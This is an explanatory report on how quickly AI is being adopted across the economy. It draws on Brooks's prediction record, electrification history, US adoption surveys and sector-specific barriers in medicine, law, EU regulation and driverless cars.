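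| *AI in 2035* | 2025–2035 | Plateau, then cheap continual learning | Gradual, then everywhere | AI assists workers | Steady | Governments favour open AI |
| Brooks | 2018–2050 | Robots and AI improve slowly | Slow | — | — | A big city bans human drivers from one area by 2031 |

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is the only one of these writers with a long record of predictions to check. He co-founded the robot maker iRobot and has worked in AI since 1976. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He labelled each prediction "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime".

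They are separate events and don't add up to a scenario, but his reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He argues that research ideas, hype, large deployments and economy-wide changes each move at their own speed, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one.

Brooks's best prediction was that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published work on it. Large language models became that next big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky on the date and had no idea it would be language models. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and planned to double that in 2026.

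He has predicted some things too early and others too late. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory of context to be in use by 2025, but in January 2026 he judged that this had not happened. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but Blue Origin paused its programme that January. He had also said that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, but by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one.

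Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss. He uses that label for achievements that look like the promised thing but rely on hidden human help. He has a point, since when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests faster than remote staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. But his label obscures how a company can put an imperfect system into service years early if it pays people to cover the gaps, and passengers may not mind.

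The larger problem is that a "no earlier than" prediction comes true even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. In January 2026 he wrote that he now looked like an extreme optimist, and later that year he marked the prediction correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Both judgements are fair, because he had named only the earliest possible date. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would have scored very well. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether his level of confidence was right.

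The record does show he was a better guide than the people selling the technology. He collected 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars, mostly in 2017. Of the 18 due by the end of 2025, none had come true. This is good evidence for discounting promoters' dates, but weaker evidence that a sceptic can predict when something will happen. The evidence also comes largely from vehicles and robots, which have to work safely around people, so it may not apply to office software.

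There are exceptions even among machines. Brooks did not foresee that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow by 38% a year for eight years. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches, so it didn't have to wait for anyone else to change their plans.

Electric cars are the clearest test of slow adoption on his list, because they already worked and were on sale in 2018. In the United States they went from 5.3% of new sales in early 2022 to the low level that surprised even Brooks. In Norway they reached 89% in 2024, which he attributes largely to taxes on petrol cars. Both countries are rich and had access to the same technology, but their shares ended up differing by about a factor of ten, mostly because of policy. Putting dates on the normal technology view therefore means starting from how quickly people are taking up AI, then guessing how their governments and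 employers will respond.

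## How fast is AI spreading?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has gained users in the United States faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Yet in the spring of 2026, Americans used it in only about 6% of their working hours. People who call its spread unprecedented tend to cite how quickly it gained users, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite how much people use it.

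### Why factories gained so little from electricity for 40 years

The historical case for delay comes mainly from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why productivity had grown so slowly during a wave of inventions in microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology. He argued that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

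A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long shaft below the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, and owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory working as before.

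The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own electric motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread the factory over a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still ran well had little reason to scrap it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that firms in many industries also had to learn by experiment how best to run such factories, and that workers ended up with more autonomy.

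In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright find that productivity in American manufacturing began to grow much faster after the First World War, and they credit the new kind of factory built around the dynamo.

It isn't obvious how much of this applies to AI. Factories spent some of the 40 years waiting for old buildings to wear out, and a law firm has no shafts and belts to replace. In an earlier, longer version of his essay, David (1989) warned that his comparison between the dynamo and the computer would have many limitations if taken very literally. The lesson most likely to apply to AI seems to be that a firm gains little from a new tool unless it reorganizes its work. We can't tell from one case how long that reorganization takes.

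### Adoption lags and the S-curve

Economists have also measured adoption delays across many technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, put the average at 42 years for 25 technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse* (World Intellectual Property Organization) added newer digital and energy technologies and found an average of 41 years.

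These numbers measure the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, averaged across poor countries as well as rich ones, so they support "decades" less strongly than they seem to. By that standard, generative AI reached most of the world within months. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones such as railways and telegraphs, which often took many decades to reach a country.

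A technology can arrive in a country quickly and still be little used for a long time. If you plot the use of a technology over time in several countries, the curves tend to have a similar shape. Some are further to the right because the technology arrived later, and some are lower because people use it less, even long after it arrived. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper estimates that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, on average.

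The usual picture of adoption is an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt at first, then more do as they see others using the technology and its price falls, and finally growth slows because almost everyone who wants it has it. The standard formula is the logistic curve. If A is the percentage of people who have adopted, K is the percentage who ever will, and r sets the speed of adoption, then A grows each year by about r × A × (1 − A/K). With K at 100 and r at 0.5, A grows by about 2 points a year when it is 5%, more than 12 points at 50%, and about 2 points at 95%.

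Early data reveal little about how far a technology will eventually spread. While A is small, the term in brackets in the formula is close to 1 whatever K is, so a technology that will stop at 30% of the population can look just like one that will reach everybody.

A second difficulty is that counting users does not measure how much they use AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once you measure how intensively people use them. For example, the share of homes with a telephone cannot exceed 100%, but the number of calls can keep growing, so *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* tracks landline calls relative to a country's output. The number of AI users could likewise level off while the hours they spend on it keep rising, or grow quickly while the hours barely change.

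### People and firms

The best-known evidence that AI is spreading fast is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading item in the whole debate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that a social network is of little use until your friends join, that Spotify began as an invitation-only service, and that Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. Threads and Pokémon Go grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads was something of a disappointment. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, after it had reached the people who readily try new products.

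The chart does show a slowdown, but it didn't last. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024. However, a weekly user may be someone who asked for one recipe, so company counts like this are poor evidence for either side.

Surveys give better evidence of how many people use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every few months since 2024. They copied their wording from questions the US government had asked about computers since 1984, so that they could compare the spread of the two technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 39.4% of these adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Their regularly updated series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6% for that summer and 61.8%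 for the second quarter of 2026. The 5.2-point revision to the 2024 figure equals about six months of growth, which is a reason not to read much into any single quarter.

AI has spread among American adults much faster than the internet or the personal computer did. AI use passed 60% of adults about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took six or seven years to reach that share after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Computer use stood at about 70% in 2003, 22 years after IBM released its personal computer. These comparisons depend on the start dates chosen. Bick and colleagues note that three popular computers were already on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's spread look even slower.

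Most of AI's early lead over the personal computer came from use outside work. In 2024, 34% of adults used AI outside their jobs, compared with 5% for computers in 1984. Use at work was almost level, with 27% of workers using AI two years after ChatGPT's release and 25% using a computer three years after the IBM PC's. Bick, Blandin and Deming have since revised their figures, and the published 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* shows AI ahead at work too. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

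The share of employees counted as using AI at work depends on how often they must use it to qualify. In February 2026, Gallup polled 23,717 American employees on how often they used AI in their jobs. Half had used it at some point over the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. But only 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

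Firms report much less AI use than their workers do. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared the available surveys and found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, against about 41% of workers in November 2025. The Bureau's figure for firms had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, but the Bureau then changed its question, so the older and newer figures aren't comparable. On the new question, the share of firms rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% at the end of July 2026, an annual growth rate of about a third.

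The gap between AI adoption rates among firms and among workers exists partly because most firms are small, and a survey of firms gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. But it also reflects workers who use AI without any decision by their employer, and such use is central to the case for rapid diffusion.

### Hours of work

The 2024 study found that about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the share of work hours the most important number.

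The range is wide because Bick, Blandin and Deming had to calculate it from survey answers given in broad bands. They asked people on how many days in the past week they had used AI at work, and for how long on those days. Someone who worked five eight-hour days might have used AI on "some but not all" of them, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each of those days. That person used AI for at least 0.6% of their working hours (15 minutes on one day) and at most nearly 10% (just under an hour on each of four days). The economists worked out both figures for every respondent and added them up. The totals were small mainly because 76% of workers had not used AI at work that week and counted as zero.

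In November 2024 the survey offered narrower bands. For example, it split "some but not all" days into one day and more than one, which raised the minimum for the worker above to half an hour if they chose more than one. The estimate rose to between 1.3% and 5.4% of hours, and the version published in 2026 gives 1% to 7%. The figure now published is a single number, which the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explain is the midpoint between the two bounds. Part of the difference between the original 0.5–3.5% and the latest figure therefore comes from changes in method rather than growth.

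Except for those on firms, the figures below avoid most of that problem. The figures on hours, time saved and weekly use come from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% (Q3 2024) | 61.8% (Q2 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% (Q3 2024) | 45.2% (Q2 2026) |
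| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) |
| Work hours saved, by users' own estimate | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (Q2 2026) |
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (end of July 2026) |

AI's share of working hours grew by about half in a year and a half, which is fast, but most of the growth came from new users. Dividing the hours by the number of people who used AI in a given week gives an average of about 15% of each user's working time in late 2024 and about 16% in mid-2026, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Existing users may have increased their use by more than this suggests, since newcomers probably use AI less and lower the average. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more.

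More surprisingly, by the same kind of division, an hour of using AI saved about 23 minutes in late 2024 and about 21 minutes in mid-2026, although the models improved enormously in between. People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, so the small fall means little. Still, if better models quickly made ordinary work faster, we would expect the number to rise.

Use also looks limited when you break jobs into tasks. Bick, Blandin and Deming showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they regularly did with AI. Their September 2026 column on the results, republished by Equitable Growth as *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people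 who do them, and that share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. Nearly nine in ten computer research scientists use AI, but for different parts of their jobs.

Occupation only weakly predicts whether someone uses AI, and experience is a stronger predictor of use. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it at home. Bick, Blandin and Deming think this means learning to use AI takes effort but carries over from one task to the next, and they expect use to deepen as more people gain experience. Their explanation is quite close to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why adoption takes time, though it gives no reason to think the learning must take decades.

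### The argument over deployment

Before GPT-5, under 1% of ChatGPT users ran a "thinking" model on a given day. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking evidence that deployment is not diffusion, because hundreds of millions of people seem to have ignored a better tool they could have selected with a click.

GPT-5 automated the choice of whether to use a thinking model for a question, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. They count this in their favour, because OpenAI had to do the slow work of building a better product. But once OpenAI removed the menu that had limited use for most of a year, use rose almost at once, without users learning anything or changing their habits. Some apparently slow diffusion may be due to bad design, which a software company can fix for everyone in one release.

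Their other example is stronger, and shows that high overall use can hide very little change in the work that matters most. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12% in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The strongest argument that AI will spread unusually fast is that people can use it without buying new hardware. Using a computer in 1984 meant buying an expensive machine, and getting on the internet in 1996 required a modem and a contract. ChatGPT is free or cheap and runs on devices people already own. Narayanan and Kapoor use this price difference to discount the comparison with computers, since a person who paid for one was presumably more committed to using it. Their objection is fair if the comparison is meant to show how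 much people value AI, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because a low price is one of the main reasons things spread. They partly concede this in their guide, which says that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it mainly makes adoption feel faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it.

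People can also adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Bick and colleagues cite Aaron Levie, the founder of the online storage company Box, who remembers that in the early 2010s, employees who disliked their company's software signed up for Box and brought it into work themselves. For the first couple of years, the IT department often wasn't involved. If AI spreads the same way, the Census Bureau's figures for firms will lag well behind their employees' use of it.

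But firms can gain only so much from AI that employees use privately. Bick and colleagues point out that an employee who finishes a report early without telling anyone may work more slowly that afternoon. A manager also can't reorganise a department around a tool that nobody admits to using. The workplace is then like a factory where workers have brought in their own electric motors but the old shafts and belts are still in place.

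The third argument is the growth of AI companies' revenue. It is harder to dismiss than a count of users, since people who try a free chatbot out of curiosity pay nothing. Fast-growing revenue shows that some customers value AI highly, but not how widely its use has spread. A company can buy licences for staff who rarely open the program, and a few heavy users, such as programmers, can account for a large part of the total.

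### Measures that could settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI adoption might have been much slower than computer adoption, depending on the measure. The natural measure would be hours of use, but the government's surveys in the 1980s did not record how long people used computers, so nobody can show whether the claim is right.

Better evidence will have to come from the next few years. The number of users will soon be a poor measure of AI's spread, because it is already high and can't rise much further. Hours per user and the share of tasks that most people do with AI are more informative. If each user still spends about 16% of the week on AI in 2028, and only a few per cent of tasks are ones that most people do with AI, it will be hard to argue that AI is spreading through work unusually fast. If both figures have doubled or tripled, the comparison with electricity will look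 weak. These thresholds are only suggestions, since neither side has committed to any.

The hours measure also misses work that AI does unattended, and this flaw will get worse. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask how long people spend "actively using" AI. An agent that works through a company's invoices overnight takes up nobody's time, so a firm that handed over whole jobs could report fewer assisted hours than one whose staff chat with AI all day. Surveys will need to measure what share of the invoices, contracts or reports AI completed and how much of that a person checked. Narayanan and Kapoor want measurements to separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, and work where errors have minor consequences from work where they have serious ones.

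The history of factory electrification suggests also counting the firms that have changed their job descriptions, approval rules and team sizes because of AI. A firm that has done so and one that has only bought a few chatbot subscriptions can both answer yes when the Census Bureau asks whether they use AI.

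## What slows adoption in each sector?

Organisations have four main reasons to hold back from AI products that already work. Errors can have serious consequences, much of the knowledge a job requires isn't written down, the law restricts who may do certain work, and nobody is sure who will pay when something goes wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". That seems too strong for errors, which developers can reduce, but about right for licensing, because AI developers can't give themselves permission to practise law.

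### When errors cost more than the time saved

AI is worth using on a task if the time it saves outweighs the time spent checking its work and the average harm from errors that slip through. Suppose AI saves 30 minutes on a document, checking takes 10 minutes, and one document in a hundred contains an error that the checker misses. If a missed error takes five hours to fix, that adds an average of three minutes per document, and the tool is well worth using. If it takes fifty hours, the average rises to 30 minutes, and the same tool takes more time than it saves. The capability-reliability gap therefore matters much more in a hospital than in a marketing department, and less to programmers, who can often test their code before anyone relies on it.

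Long tasks widen the gap. If errors are independent, an AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 95% of the time. Better AI can remove much of this obstacle.

Buyers need evidence that the AI is reliable, and evidence about rare errors takes a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 cases, a bank would have to see about 30,000 cases in a row without one. When the developer releases a new model, the bank can't be sure that the old record still applies. Laboratory tests also miss problems that seem obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

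In Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the broadest evidence that safety slows adoption is a list of about 50 ways organisations use software to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of this software uses decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none of it uses the methods behind modern language models. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation. Another possible reason is that complicated models predict people's behaviour only slightly better than simple ones, in which case organisations lose little by waiting.

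### Knowledge nobody wrote down

An experienced accounts clerk may know that one supplier bills twice every December and that another's invoices always need a phone call. If nobody has written this down, an AI system can't learn it from the company's documents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers will therefore have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because companies may not want to share sensitive data and privacy rules may forbid it.

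Before adoption can proceed, somebody has to record the exceptions or let the AI work under supervision until it has encountered most of them. Managers then have to redesign the work around it. Better AI could do much of the first step. A system that remembered every correction and knew when to ask a question would learn a workplace faster than today's systems, and *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI would go much further. It is harder to see how better AI would settle disputes over the redesign, such as which department gives up its right to approve payments.

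AI companies have started to do some of this work for their customers. OpenAI sends engineers to firms such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on tools that give personalised advice about pesticides. This should speed up adoption at large customers, but it would be expensive to repeat at every small firm.

### Permission and blame

Some laws allow only licensed people to do certain work, and others require a company to prove that a product is safe before selling it. Better AI can help a company pass a safety test, but where the law requires a licensed person, adoption has to wait until a legislature, regulator or court changes the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate AI wherever its mistakes could have serious consequences, though they call worries about "runaway bureaucracy" credible.

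Liability can prevent adoption even where the law allows it. If AI gives harmful advice, the victim might sue the professional who passed it on, the employer who bought the system or the company that developed it. Until courts or contracts settle who pays, each of them has a reason to hold back, or to insist that a person check everything, which uses up the time the AI saves.

An insurer could take on the risk, but insurers set their prices largely from past claims, and a new AI system has none. Insurers also need claims not to arrive all at once. A faulty model could give the same bad advice to the clients of a thousand firms in one week, whereas a careless accountant harms only their own clients. An insurer might respond by excluding AI errors from its policies, capping what it will pay, or covering only work that a person has reviewed. Adoption could proceed once insurers have a few years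 of claims to study, or sooner if developers agree to pay for their systems' mistakes. More reliable AI would make claims rarer, but insurers would still need to see a system run for a while before they could know how reliable it was.

### Medicine

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The model seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

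One of the sepsis model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The model was therefore partly predicting what doctors had already worked out. This made it look accurate on old records, but an alert is of little use after a doctor has prescribed the antibiotics.

The episode doesn't fit very well with the argument Narayanan and Kapoor use it to support, that safety slows the adoption of complicated models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a form of logistic regression, one of the simple, old methods that cautious organisations are supposed to prefer. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, and the paper notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients.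 Hospitals were then slow to replace the flawed original. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a more complicated method and no longer has the original's known flaws. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better in all four systems. The table shows the new version's results when each system's alarm is set to catch 60% of cases.

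| Health system | Accuracy | Risk score that sets off the alarm (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At least 74% of the alarms were false in every system. Real performance was probably somewhat worse than the table shows, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed in the patient's first hour, before a blood count was available. The alarm setting also varied a lot, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting might miss many of the patients Michigan would catch. *Transforming sepsis management* attributes such differences to hospitals' patients, practices and data. Even a good model therefore needs a local trial, much as an AI system for invoices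 has to learn each company's exceptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices, as an example of how regulation limits the speed of adoption. A company seeking approval for an AI diagnostic tool has to show that it works for a particular use, and may need another review if it changes the tool substantially. Better AI would make the evidence stronger, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. The Epic case shows that medical software can spread widely without good independent evidence, so a strict regulator doesn't guarantee slow adoption.

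Malpractice law could slow adoption in medicine at first and speed it up later, even if the law itself doesn't change. Courts judge doctors largely by what competent colleagues would have done. While few doctors follow AI advice, a doctor who follows it and harms a patient has a weak legal defense, and one who ignores it is fairly safe from liability. Once most doctors consult AI, a doctor who ignored a correct warning will have to justify ignoring it.

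Doctors can also use AI informally, since nobody has to approve a private question to a chatbot. Yet few asked one for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, while many more used AI to transcribe notes. Regulation can't explain much of that difference, so doubts about reliability, or habit, probably do. A doctor who was in the room can correct a note in seconds, but checking a diagnosis can take as long as making one. The chatbots of 2024 were also far weaker than today's, and the share of doctors who ask them for second opinions may well have risen since.

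### Law

Law has an obstacle that could cancel much of AI's benefit even if every lawyer used AI. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the normal technology framework to American legal services.

In law, one barrier to AI adoption is the ban on practising without a licence, which is a felony in some places. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but one of the options is "laches", a defence for cases where the other side waited unreasonably long to sue. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, then asked a federal court to protect them from the licensing rules. The court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the decision because the judge had applied the wrong legal test.

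An AI system could explain a legal form to everyone for almost nothing, but it is unclear whether that would count as practising law. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced legal challenges over this question in at least four states since 2011. Curl and colleagues object mainly that the rules are vague and differ between states, which discourages new competitors, including good ones. Better AI might make the problem worse, because a program's work looks more like a lawyer's when it involves more judgement.

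States can relax these rules quickly and then tighten them again. Arizona let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses authorised under its scheme grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah ran a similar scheme and received only 20 complaints in total. Lawyers and business groups asked the supreme courts of both states to limit the schemes. Utah's court raised the entry requirements, and the number of businesses there fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in 2025.

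Companies can also defeat a rule by growing too fast for anyone to enforce it. Curl and colleagues note that Uber and Airbnb accepted fines and became so common that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise their services. Chatbots could defeat legal licensing rules in the same way. Someone facing a debt claim can already ask ChatGPT what "laches" means, and any state would struggle to prevent millions of such conversations.

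The second obstacle is competition between the two sides in a dispute. Clients pay for outcomes, such as a good settlement, which often depend on whose lawyers do better. If AI lets both sides file twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage, but both have more to read and answer.

Curl and colleagues see a precedent in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them, and lawyers used this to raise their opponents' costs. One side can request too many documents, and the other can bury the important ones among irrelevant files. An association of civil defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000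 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The cost figures are old, and both sets of numbers come from people with reason to complain about discovery.

This kind of competition limits what clients gain from AI, but it probably speeds up adoption, since a law firm that doesn't use AI is at a disadvantage against opponents that do. Almost all lawyers could therefore end up using AI while legal bills stay as high as before. The argument is weaker for work without an opponent, such as writing a will, and for disputes in which one side has no lawyer. A debtor who uses AI to answer a bad claim instead of ignoring it may gain a great deal, even if the debt collector also uses AI.

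Judges are the last bottleneck. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects AI to increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that giving the federal courts all the money now spent on civil legal aid would increase their capacity by at most 30%. AI may already be helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster, but Curl and colleagues think such gains are limited while people still make the decisions. They acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement. Others may prefer a quick ruling from a machine to a two-year wait, and Curl and colleagues would allow AI arbitration if both sides freely agreed to it.

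### Europe's postponed rules

European companies have also had to plan around unclear rules. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks systematically, maintain a quality management system and show that their products comply. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, lists screening job applicants, credit scoring and education among the high-risk uses.

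These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up the national bodies meant to assess compliance. Without the standards, companies trying to comply had to guess what would be enough.

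The delay probably helps a company that wants to use AI on job applications this year, because it can start without the extra duties. The AI Act also generally exempts systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to adopt before December 2027. The delay helps a bank less if it is choosing a credit-scoring system that it expects to keep improving for ten years. A major redesign would bring the system under the duties, and the bank may have to choose a system before it knows exactly what the duties will require.

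The timing of the change also added to the uncertainty. The European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but the final text appeared only on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. For eight months, companies had to decide whether to spend money preparing for a date that might move. Some may now count on the next deadline moving too. The 16-month delay will have been useful if the standards arrive well before December 2027, but it will mostly have prolonged the uncertainty if they are late again.

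Other parts of the new law could speed up adoption for longer. It narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, it also creates an EU-wide "sandbox" in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Arizona and Utah used the same approach for legal services.

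### Driving

In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none finished. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 Waymo served five American cities. Brooks estimates that it had perhaps 1,000 cars on the road in San Francisco that December.

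Most of those two decades went into making self-driving cars safe enough rather than persuading people to ride in them. Passengers needed an app but no training, so the cars are strong evidence that poor reliability can hold a technology back, but we can't learn much from them about how slowly habits change. Once Waymo had a working service, it planned to double its number of cities in a year.

Cruise, a General Motors company, shows how much damage one serious error can do. It was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. Then one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed the company in December 2024.

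Waymo pays people to deal with some of the remaining errors. Someone can earn about $20 for closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks thinks the number of human interventions will decide whether driverless taxis make a profit. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed a weakness in this arrangement, because Waymo had enough remote staff for an ordinary day but not for hundreds of cars needing the same help at once. An insurer would also worry about so many cars having the same problem together. But Waymo could respond by sending one software update to every car, whereas a thousand human drivers would each have to learn the lesson separately.

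Liability is also simpler for Waymo than for Epic. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the taxis, so an injured person knows whom to sue, and Google's parent company has the money to pay. When a sepsis alert fails, Epic, the hospital and the doctor can all blame one another. AI may spread faster in risky work if its developers sell a finished service and accept responsibility for it, rather than selling a tool to professionals who bear the risk.

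### Air traffic control

The need for coordination slows adoption in air traffic control, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an institution stuck with old technology. Ground equipment has to work with equipment in the aircraft, and controllers have to keep planes moving while they learn the new system. An airline that upgrades early gains little until the others follow. Better AI would make a new system more attractive, but someone would still have to pay for the upgrade before the others did.

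Air traffic control is an extreme example, since few people would want to try out new software on crowded airspace. It shows how long the slowest parts of government might take to adopt new technology, but it isn't a good guide to the rest. A government office that uses AI to draft letters faces much weaker obstacles.

A crisis can remove this kind of obstacle quickly. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the American government began to pay for video appointments at home for older patients across the country, after years of mostly limiting them to rural areas. Doctors and patients already had the equipment, and the main change was the rule on payment. But a crisis can also create obstacles. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new rules that halt trading when prices move too far. A bad enough AI accident could similarly lead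 to new restrictions in hospitals or banks.

### Large firms

Most work in large companies needs no licence and endangers nobody, so one might expect AI to change it quickly. Large companies are certainly buying and installing AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

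Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. Yet 80% of those who used AI in their own jobs said it made them more productive. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a company may also fail to benefit from time its employees really do save. If AI helps an analyst finish a report on Tuesday but the committee that needs it still meets on Friday, the company gains nothing from having it three days early.

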